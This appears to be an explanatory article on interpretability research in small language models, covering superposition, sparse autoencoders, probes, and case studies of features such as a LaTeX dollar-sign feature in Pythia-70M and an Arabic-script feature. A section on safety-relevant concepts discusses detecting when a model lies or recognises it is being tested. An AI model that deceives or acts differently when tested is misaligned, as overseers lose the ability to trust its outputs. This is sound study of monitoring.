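# Which concepts can be read from the activations of small language models, and whether models track concepts that matter for safety

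## Activations, features and what it takes to show that a model tracks a concept

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. In doing so, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Engineers specify how a model learns, but not what these numbers will represent. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Much of this research looks for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept a person can name. Examples of such concepts are an apostrophe, a person's name, a false statement and a request for help with a crime.

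Much of this work uses small models, with up to about ten billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because a university group can run them and inspect every activation. Pythia-70M, one of a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released for study, has only 70 million. It is easy to find a pattern in such a model that correlates with a concept in one set of examples, but much harder to show that the model tracks the concept rather than something that happened to accompany it.

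### From a sentence to a prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The sentence "Let's go home" might begin with three tokens: "Let", the apostrophe and "s". To predict "s" from the two tokens before it, the model starts by looking up a learned vector for each of them. This vector, which has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

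Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a layer of a standard transformer makes two additions to the stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, and writing h for the vectors that enter the layer:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn, the attention step, moves information between tokens. Several attention heads work in parallel. For the apostrophe, each head computes a "query" vector from the apostrophe's stream and a "key" vector from every token so far, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and turns the results into weights that sum to 1. It then uses those weights to average another set of vectors, the "values", and adds the result to the apostrophe's stream. If the weight on "Let" is high, the apostrophe's stream now contains information about that word. The apostrophe can therefore have different activations in "Let's" and in "don't".

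The MLP step processes each token separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where the matrix W₁ expands the vector into a longer list, σ is a nonlinear function, and W₂ maps the list back to 512 entries. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. A neuron whose weights match "apostrophe after *Let*" would have a large value here and a value near zero almost everywhere else.

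After the last layer, the model multiplies the apostrophe's vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula then converts the logits into probabilities. In a model that has learned English, "s" should have one of the highest probabilities.

Each step adds to the stream, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the attention heads and MLPs added. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additivity as central to the field. Since the vector is a sum, it makes sense to ask whether some part of it stands for "apostrophe", and what would happen to the "s" if one subtracted that part.

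### More features than dimensions

Neurons are a natural place to look for features because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. No such operation singles out the 512 coordinates of the residual stream, so a feature there may lie along any direction. But many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, though researchers dispute how common this is.

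Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation. Under their superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Two dimensions and three features are enough to show how this works. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so space them 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

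Each direction has length 1, so the cosine of the angle between any two is their dot product. For f₁ and f₂ that is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × (√3/2) = −0.5, and the other pairs give the same value. If only f₁ is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). We read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two readings of −0.5 are interference, because f₁ changes the readings of features that are absent. A ReLU sets both to zero, which leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

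The arrangement works less well with two features on. The sum f₁ + f₂ is (1/2, √3/2), which gives readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features appear at half their strength. With all three on, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as with none. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse (rarely active). If each of the three is independently active on one input in a hundred, about 1 percent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with 57 percent if each is active half the time.

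The coordinates in this example are also polysemantic. The first coordinate is 1 when f₁ is on and −0.5 when either of the other features is on. Someone who inspected the coordinates one by one, as one inspects neurons, would find none that responds to only one feature.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then rebuild it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In one setup, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, it never stored more features than it had dimensions. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is the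 equilateral triangle above. The number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have far more room. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model with all features equally important, and shows that the directions can stay perpendicular until the represented features outnumber the dimensions, after which they have to overlap.

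So training can produce superposition, but it is less certain that it does so in language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their work carries over to real networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately, and that the main tool for undoing superposition can return interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

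### Finding a direction

That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, one can try to learn the stock. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did so for Pythia-70M and its larger sibling Pythia-410M. For an activation vector x, their SAE computes

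c = ReLU(Mx + b) (the encoder)

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … (the decoder)

and training adjusts M and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The rows of M are the feature directions, which together form the dictionary. The encoder measures how strongly each feature is present, and the bias b can suppress weak readings, such as those from interference. The decoder scales each direction by its feature's measured strength and adds the results. The squared error in the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second term penalises total feature activation, and α sets the strength of that penalty.

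The triangle shows why the second term is needed. Its three directions sum to zero, so the coefficients (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) rebuild the activation (1, 0) equally well. The first set has a penalty of α and the second 4α, so the penalty favours the description with a single active feature. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients of features that are present, which is a known drawback. Some later designs avoid this by keeping only the k largest coefficients and setting the rest to zero.

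An SAE finds directions but doesn't label them with concepts. One of the dictionary sizes that Cunningham and colleagues used, twice the width of the stream, gives Pythia-70M 1,024 directions per layer. That is too many to interpret by hand, so they automated the process. GPT-4 described each feature from texts on which it fired, and a language model used the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features in one early layer, taken in arbitrary order, "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19 and a description involving the letter W scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no description at all.

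A probe instead starts with a concept and labelled examples. It is a simple classifier trained on the activations for those examples. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the linear version as logits = Wh + b. For a yes-or-no concept, this reduces to one direction w and one threshold, and the probe's output is yes when w·h exceeds the threshold. A difference-of-means direction takes even less compute. It is the mean activation over examples with the concept minus the mean over examples without it. The dot product of a new activation with this direction serves as a score.

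Both methods can only find what someone thought to look for. An SAE needs no labels, but its features may match no concept of interest, and some of them may change when one retrains it from another random start. (Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, turn an activation into a sentence instead of a set of coefficients.)

### What counts as evidence

Four questions help test whether a proposed direction is a feature. Is the concept decodable, meaning that a detector can read it from the activations? Does the feature fire on the concept and on little else? Does changing the feature change the model's behaviour as its supposed meaning predicts? Does the finding hold on new data, including data chosen to rule out other explanations?

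A probe's success in decoding a concept may reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the activations encode. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also trained probes on a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so a probe could do well only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

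| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The probes scored about the same on the real task, part-of-speech tagging. But a probe that learns arbitrary labels with 92.8 percent accuracy would probably have scored well on parts of speech whatever ELMo had encoded about grammar. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units lowered its accuracy on the control task to 80.6 percent and barely changed its accuracy on the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of the control. In real language "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control always gives it the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation and the task looks little like language. The objection is fair, and it means that selectivity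 only tests whether a probe succeeds by memorising a label for each word. For a concept such as falsehood, which applies to whole statements, a probe trained on the activations of an untrained model is a more natural baseline.

A feature nearly always looks more specific to one concept in the texts that activate it most strongly than it does across its whole range of activations. "Apostrophe", for example, is a slightly inaccurate label for one feature that Cunningham and colleagues studied. They counted tokens across the feature's whole range and found mostly apostrophes at high activations, with other punctuation mixed in at low ones. The feature also missed some apostrophes, such as those in "don't" and "they'll", for which the dictionary had separate features.

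Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can still mislead when the concept is rare. Suppose a detector flags 99 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones, and one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million requests, it flags 990 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about nine in ten flagged requests are harmless.

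Answering the question about behaviour requires an intervention. Ablation removes a feature from the activations h, and steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction v to them, giving h + αv. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated their apostrophe feature, the logit for "s" fell most, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's".

The result of an ablation depends on the method. A common method deletes the whole component of the activation along a direction, which can damage other features. In the triangle, when only f₂ is active, deleting the component along f₁ lowers the reading of f₂ from 1 to 0.75, even though f₁ was absent. Subtracting only the amount that an SAE attributes to f₁, here zero, avoids this damage. An ablation that has no effect is not decisive either, because a model may hold the same information in several places. Steering can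 instead produce a false positive. Barez and colleagues warn that a large push may alter many features at once and produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A minimum check is to push equally hard along random directions.

The remaining problem is confounds, which are things that vary with the concept in the test data and could explain the result instead. If most of the false statements in a dataset contain "not", a probe for falsehood may be detecting that word. Testing the probe on new topics, paraphrases, other languages and pairs of texts that differ only in the concept might reveal this, but testing it on more data of the same sort will not.

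Philosophers ask a related question about when an internal state represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and tied each to an experiment.

For a model to track a property, its activations must carry information about that property. A successful probe shows that they do, because its average loss is an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A yes-or-no property with even odds starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it.

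Use requires that the model draw on that information for its task. To test this, researchers can apply an ablation that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain but leaves probes for other properties unchanged. If the output then gets worse, the model was using the information. Other properties must be left unchanged because damage to them could also make the output worse. For example, to complete "The man with the children … at us" with "waves", a model needs to represent the man as singular. An edit that removes number might also damage the model's representation of which noun is the subject, and the model would then get the verb wrong for a reason unrelated to number.

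The misrepresentation criterion requires that an activation can represent something incorrectly. Harding imagines a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. If shifting the activation towards "noun" corrects the classification, then the activation had misrepresented the word, which explains the model's error.

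Some papers reject parts of this list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation as a criterion and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the account less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds misrepresentation redundant for its purposes, and requires a belief to be accurate, coherent, uniform and used. Coherence means agreement among logically related statements, so it has no counterpart for a concept like grammatical number. The possibility of error still seems important for safety, because a detector that always agreed with the facts could not reveal that a model has them wrong.

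A concept is decodable if a detector can read it from the model's activations, whether or not the model uses it. Tracking is a stronger claim. It means that the model has and uses an internal state that still follows the concept in new situations, where the usual wording is missing. A high probe score on one dataset supports only the claim that the concept is decodable.

### Concepts that matter for safety

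A concept is relevant to safety if reading it from a model's activations would help an operator prevent harm. Harmful content is the familiar example. It is a property of the text, so a person can tell whether a request seeks instructions for building a weapon by reading it. The main difficulty is confounds. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" contains a violent verb but is a harmless question about programming.

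Lying and being tested are concepts about the model's own conduct or situation, and the text alone does not show whether they apply. A false answer is a lie only if the model has the right answer available and gives another; otherwise it is a mistake. Researchers who want examples of lies must first rule out mistakes. If they instruct the model to lie, the instruction becomes a confound. The same prompt produces the same activations whether an evaluator or a customer sends it, so no detector can tell the two cases apart. At most, a model can track signs of a test in its input, such as an implausibly neat scenario.

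Examining activations is also most promising for these concepts because, as Barez and colleagues argue, outputs alone may not reveal deception. But it is easy to confuse such a concept with talk about it. A feature that fires on a novel about a swindler, a dictionary entry for "deceit" and a customer's complaint about a dishonest salesman represents the topic of lying. A monitor needs a feature that fires when the model itself lies, even if nothing in the conversation mentions honesty.

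A plain sum of concept directions doesn't capture who does what to whom. Zhang and McCoy give the example of an activation that is just the sum of a vector for 2, one for 1 and one for 7, which would be the same for the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1. Likewise, "the user deceives the assistant" and "the assistant deceives the user" would have the same activation. They propose that models bind each item to a role, such as subject or object. Approximations built this way accounted for more than 60 percent of the variance in how Qwen3-8B and two larger language models encoded short sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. If they are right, a monitor for deception has to find these roles as well as a direction for "deceives".

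## The LaTeX dollar sign in Pythia-70M

In ordinary text, a dollar sign comes before an amount of money. In LaTeX, a typesetting language that mathematicians use, it opens or closes a formula. Telling these uses apart helps a language model, because "100" is a likely next token in one case and "x" in the other. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2023), Logan Riggs, a researcher working with EleutherAI, reported more than 600 features in the MLP of Pythia-70M's layer 2. Riggs examined one feature far more closely than the rest, and it seems to fire on dollar signs that open a formula.

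Riggs trained an SAE on the 2,048 neurons of that MLP instead of on the residual stream. Each feature in its dictionary is therefore a list of 2,048 numbers, one for each neuron. When the model read "Let u be f(8). Let w", the SAE rebuilt the neurons' activations at the final "w" mostly from two features:

activation ≈ 4 × (the letter "w") + 7 × ("Let" followed by a variable name)

The SAE provides the directions and their strengths, 4 and 7, and Riggs provides the names in brackets. The first feature depends only on the current token, but the second also depends on the word before it, so attention must already have moved information about "Let" to the position of "w".

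### Feature 52

The dollar-sign feature is number 52 in the dictionary. Riggs ran 500,000 tokens through the model and looked at the texts on which the feature was strongest. The feature was active on dollar signs that open a formula but not on those that close one. In the top example, its activation was 3.5 on the first opening sign and 5 on the second.

Riggs then deleted tokens from the context one at a time and measured the feature again at the last position. Deleting the final dollar sign lowered the activation from 5 to 0, but this is weak evidence because the last token was then the word "all". Deleting the end of an earlier formula was more informative, because it lowered the activation on the final dollar sign itself from 5 to 3.5. Deleting words such as "where", "let" and "for" also lowered it, and no deletion raised it by more than 0.08. The feature therefore depends on both the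 dollar sign and the mathematical context around it.

Riggs also sampled texts from each band of activation (1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on), and most were still LaTeX. One of the weakest examples was "$ 100 billion tariff", with an activation of 0.14. This suggested the hypothesis that mathematical words raise the feature's activation on a dollar sign and financial words lower it.

Invented sentences supported this hypothesis. Adding the word "sold" immediately lowered the activation, and combining mathematical words raised it. For a broader test, Riggs put every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, before the phrase "for all" followed by a dollar sign. The tokens that raised the activation most were mostly ones that end a LaTeX formula. Only 97 tokens lowered it, and the strongest had more to do with money. This is better evidence than the top examples because Riggs had the hypothesis first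 and the test could have contradicted it. However, when Riggs gave the model single tokens with no context, only the first of the most activating tokens matched the hypothesis. Riggs thought that such inputs might be too unlike normal text to count.

*Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023) describes a feature for the money sense of the symbol in a different layer of the same model, the layer-1 MLP. The feature fires on prices. In one list, its activation was 5.5 on a pound sign, 3.7 on a euro sign and 4.9 on a dollar sign. GPT-4 described it as a feature for the dollar sign in financial data, which was too narrow, and the description scored only 0.38.

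To test whether the model uses feature 52, Riggs subtracted the feature's direction, multiplied by its strength, from the neurons' activations. This seemed to affect only the predictions of LaTeX-related tokens, making some less likely and others more likely. If the feature simply helped the model write formulas, removing it should mostly make these tokens less likely. The ablation suggests that later layers use the direction in mathematical text, but it doesn't show what they use it for.

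Two further checks on the output failed. The logit lens multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens the feature promotes directly. It gave no meaningful tokens for feature 52, or for the ten features that ranked highest on the measure of agreement described below. Riggs also listed the tokens whose logits changed most under ablation, and these were nonsense. The first failure may have occurred because a layer-2 feature acts on the output through later layers, not directly. But ablation includes the effects of those layers, so this does not explain the second failure.

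Riggs also asked whether the SAE had rediscovered a single neuron. Three neurons had activations above 0.5 in all of the feature's top ten examples, and 60 were above their own 80th percentile. Depending on the threshold, the feature involved between 3 and 80 neurons, or perhaps several hundred. Riggs contrasted this with another dictionary that seemed to have copied the neurons one by one. One of its features had a single weight of 2.9 and no other above 0.04, and Riggs could not guess what it represented.

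This shows that feature 52 is a combination of neurons, but not that combinations are generally better than single neurons. Riggs chose the feature partly because it combines neurons, and noted that the model also has neurons with one clear meaning. A fairer test would be to label dollar signs as LaTeX or money and measure how well the feature, the best neuron and the best small group of neurons separate them. Riggs suggested a similar test but left it for later.

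### Counting features by agreement

Riggs did not put 600 features through these checks. The figure rests on agreement between two dictionaries from separate training runs. For a feature f in one dictionary, its maximum cosine similarity (MCS) with the other dictionary, D′, is

MCS(f, D′) = the largest value of cos(f, g) for any feature g in D′

An MCS of 1 means the other dictionary contains exactly the same direction. Feature 52 scored about 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees. Riggs reasoned that an SAE can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so a direction that two SAEs find is probably a real feature of the model.

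This idea came from experiments with artificial data. Cunningham and Riggs recount in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) that earlier researchers had built activations from a known list of features and trained SAEs of several sizes on them. When the SAEs recovered the right features, their dictionaries agreed.

In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2023) then compared dictionaries for a tiny language model whose residual stream had only 16 dimensions. They tentatively put the number of features in one MLP layer between 512 and 1,024. After labelling some of them, they estimated that roughly 600 would be easy to label. Riggs's figure of 600 is separate and comes from a much larger model. Their random sample of 31 features included the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", Greek letters, and the 9 in years such as 1990. They marked six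 of the 31 as polysemantic, four of those with a question mark.

Cunningham and Riggs repeated the comparison on a model with a 32-dimensional stream and found that the distribution of MCS had two peaks. One group of features had a near-copy in the other dictionary, and the rest scored around 0.25 to 0.4. *Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Bimodal* (2023) found that the low scores in this model had almost the same distribution as those of random vectors. It suggests that the low-scoring features could be dead (never or almost never active), could fit noise, or could be meaningful features that the other SAE missed. More than 90 percent of the features in a dictionary of 256 had a close match in a larger dictionary, compared with under 25 percent in a dictionary of 4,096.

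To see whether agreement predicts how meaningful a feature is in Pythia-70M, Riggs spent about two minutes on each of the 70 features with the highest MCS and also looked at some with low scores. Features tended to look more polysemantic as MCS fell. Most of the low-scoring features were dead, with fewer than ten activations and usually none, so Riggs could not judge them. But some looked meaningful, such as feature 1580, which affected only the token after "rom", such as "berg" or "eters".

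This is modest support for the figure of 600+. Riggs described a trend without giving a success rate or the MCS cut-off behind the count, and the top-ranked features are a poor guide to the other 500 or more. In a later update, Riggs added that dictionaries trained on more data had more low-MCS features that seemed meaningful, so one SAE had found features that another missed. *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* also suggests that the features on which dictionaries agree most may simply be common ones with simple meanings, such as the article "a" or the word "as" in comparisons.

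### Apostrophes and automated scores

Results were clearer in the residual stream. In *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, Riggs (2023) reported finding more than 3,000 features there and said that ablating them had strong, intuitive effects. He conceded that ablating the earlier 600+ features "didn't always make sense". Cunningham and colleagues, with Riggs as a lead author, then studied the residual stream more systematically.

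Their dictionary had one apostrophe feature that helps to predict "s", separate ones for "they'll" and "don't", and another for "O'Brien" and "o'clock". The symbol is the same, but the likely next token differs. This division makes sense for a model whose task is to predict the next token, though a person who asked for "the apostrophe feature" would not expect it. By contrast, the coordinate of the stream that best represented apostrophes was polysemantic. Apostrophes made up a large share of its strongest activations but explained very little of its middle and lower range.

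In the last layer, the team found a feature that predicts closing brackets. The logit lens worked on this feature, and the top tokens were all variants of a closing bracket. This fits the idea that the method failed on Riggs's layer-2 features partly because so many layers separate them from the output.

Case studies cannot show what a typical feature is like, so Cunningham and colleagues also compared average interpretability scores for 150 features per method. The comparison covered the SAE's features, the stream's own coordinates, random directions and two older methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the values are least like a bell curve. A feature that is usually off and occasionally strong would be expected to have such values.

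In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the SAE's features scored far higher than all of these. By layer 4, ICA scored about as well, and in layer 5, the final layer, the SAE had almost no advantage. Either SAEs or the scoring method works less well in later layers. Late features may be more complex. Their effect on the next token often explains them best, but GPT-4 was given only the texts on which they fired.

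An SAE could have an unfair advantage because its bias suppresses weak readings, while a PCA direction is active on about half of all inputs. The team therefore counted only the strongest few PCA or ICA directions for each token, which closed only a small part of the gap. They also scored descriptions on random texts alone, without the strongest examples. All scores fell considerably, but the SAE still led, especially in the early layers. These comparisons are more informative than the scores themselves, which can be misleading. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) obtained plausible descriptions even from models with random weights.

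The dictionaries also left out information that the model uses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer-2 stream with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing, so its predictions became much less certain. MLPs were harder still. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, which matches the many dead features that Riggs had found. (The team also ran causal tests on sentences with names, in Pythia-410M.)

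### The same data with different random seeds

If agreement marks real features, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should mostly learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired the features one to one to maximise their average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions gave the same pairing and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of features met this standard. For a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Using MCS instead of one-to-one pairing made almost no difference.

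The unshared features were often interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above the average of 0.72. The feature matched to it in the other SAE fired on fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Even with nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in no other. So a feature's absence from a second SAE is weak evidence against it, as Riggs's update had already suggested.

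These percentages do not transfer directly to Riggs's study. Paulo and Belrose used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, like those of Cunningham and colleagues, agreed more. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2 percent of features strictly matched the reference, and after 50 million, 29 percent did, although these SAEs already reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference. Low agreement can therefore mean that an SAE needs more training, even when it reconstructs the activations well.

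Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations. An average cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 percent of features are shared, so the contradiction is smaller than it seems. They also tested the assumption behind the criterion on artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions. SAEs agreed more when they recovered more of the true features, and TopK SAEs did much better than standard ones (0.97 against 0.63).

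That is a very easy case. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tried 16 artificial settings with 768 dimensions and between 3,072 and 12,288 true features. A TopK SAE's features had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true ones in the smallest setting with equally common features, and 0.18 in the largest. Across all settings and methods, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true features, which supports Riggs's intuition well. But Choi and colleagues point out that agreement alone does not prove the features are the true ones. In a real model, nobody has a list of true features to check against.

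Two SAEs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu (2026) studied several Pythia models, including Pythia-70M, and a small transformer trained on arithmetic. In the arithmetic model, restarting dead features raised the average MCS to 0.888 early in training, but it later fell below its level without restarts. Liu calls this phantom consistency. A shared random seed may have a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose suspect that it explains an earlier report of matching features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2, where all the SAEs started from the same seed.

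*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what changes between runs. It trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Many features reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never, and few fell in between. Removing the stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The descriptions of unstable features more often concerned surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of them, against 11.3 percent for stable features.

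Together, however, the unstable features spanned much the same region of activation space in every run, though each SAE divided it differently, so they were not pure noise. This suggests that Riggs's criterion is useful but limited. A direction that appears in many independent runs is a good candidate for a feature the model uses, and feature 52, at 0.99, was a reasonable choice for close study. But the number of such directions, whether 600 or 3,000, depends on the SAE's size, type and training, so it is not a count of the model's concepts.

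### The concepts that turned up

Almost all the features in these studies concern the form of text: punctuation, single words, parts of words and the contexts around them. Most of the 3,000 features Riggs found in the residual stream responded to one word or to a few related tokens, such as "not" and the "'t" of "don't". Among the broader ones, one seemed to fire on German text. Another responded to the question format of the website Stack Exchange, and its activation dropped sharply when Riggs deleted the opening "Q". A feature for surnames responded less when the first name was missing.

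None of them was a feature for honesty. Riggs wrote that researchers might be able to select honesty if they could break all of a model's behaviour down into features, and Cunningham and colleagues called it "an ambitious dream" to have a complete list of features that would rule out deception. Checking which features recur between runs may be a poor way to look for honesty or deception. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 percent, so a search that keeps only stable features is more likely to discard rare concepts than common ones like the dollar sign.

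## Arabic script, DNA and other kinds of text in a one-layer model

Riggs had to judge by eye whether feature 52 was firing on mathematics. Some kinds of text are much easier to recognise. Arabic script has its own character codes, and a long string of the letters A, C, G and T is almost certainly DNA. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used such text to check features against a measure that doesn't depend on the features.

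A team at the AI company Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens of text. Its MLP has 512 neurons, one of which responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean. The team then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors, and mostly analyzed one with 4,096. A one-layer model writes badly, but it is convenient to study because only a rescaling step and two matrix multiplications separate the neurons from the logits. One can therefore calculate fairly accurately which tokens a feature promotes.

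### The Arabic-script feature

Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens are in Arabic script. To identify them, Bricken and colleagues gave each token the score

log( P(s | Arabic) / P(s) )

where s is a string that ends at that token. The ratio measures how much more probable the string is in Arabic script than in text generally. By Bayes' rule, it equals P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, keeps Arabic script in its own blocks, so the first probability is easy to estimate. It is 1 if every character in s comes from those blocks, and the team set it to 10⁻¹⁰ if any does not. For a wholly Arabic string, the ratio is therefore roughly 1/0.0013, or 770. The team tried strings of several lengths and kept the highest score.

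With this measure they could test the feature's specificity and sensitivity. They call a feature specific if the context is usually present when the feature fires, and sensitive if the feature usually fires when the context is present. A feature that fired only on a single Arabic word would be specific, but it would miss most Arabic text. One that fired on every token would be sensitive, but it would also fire on all the text that isn't Arabic.

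The Arabic feature is highly specific. Arabic made up 81 percent of the tokens that activated it, more than 600 times its share of the data as a whole. That percentage rose with the strength of the activation, from 25 percent when the feature was barely active to 98 percent above an activation of 5. Bricken and colleagues care less about errors at weak activations because these have smaller effects on the output. Someone who wanted to detect Arabic could set the threshold at 5, but would miss more of it than with a lower threshold.

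The feature's sensitivity is lower. In a sample of texts, it missed the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the") five times, and each time another feature fired instead. The tokeniser also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The feature fires only on the second token, and a different feature fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the Arabic score was 0.74.

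An SAE learns only from activations, not from what the model does with them. If a feature's effects on the output match the texts that activate it, the match is therefore separate evidence for the feature's interpretation. When Bricken and colleagues calculated which tokens the Arabic feature promotes, Arabic characters and fragments of them formed a distinct group at the top. Ablating the feature made the Arabic tokens in real texts less probable, and the only tokens it made more probable were punctuation marks that other scripts share. The team also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, and the model's continuation fitted the feature's interpretation.

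No neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, as the feature does. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of those 20 was in Arabic. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature responds to many non-English languages.

The team trained a second transformer from a different random start and gave it its own SAE. The second dictionary contained a feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first model's Arabic feature. The two features' effects on all tokens in the vocabulary correlated at only 0.23. Most of these effects are small and look like noise, but the effects on Arabic tokens stand out in both models. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is a harder test than comparing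 two dictionaries for one model, but it is still a fairly mild test of whether different models learn the same features, because both models had the same architecture and training data.

### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

Bricken and colleagues repeated these tests for three more features. One of them is for base64, a way of writing computer data, such as an email attachment, with 64 ordinary characters (letters, digits, "+" and "/").

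| Feature | Correlation with the independent score | Correlation with the best match in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The low figures in the middle column have different causes. For DNA, the team's score treated a sequence as random draws from A, C, G and T. In the examples where the score and the feature disagreed, the feature was nearly always right. It fired on "TGG AGT", which the score did not count as DNA because of the space. It also fired on "5'-", a conventional opening for a DNA sequence, and ablating the feature there made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. The feature often misses the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only feature active.

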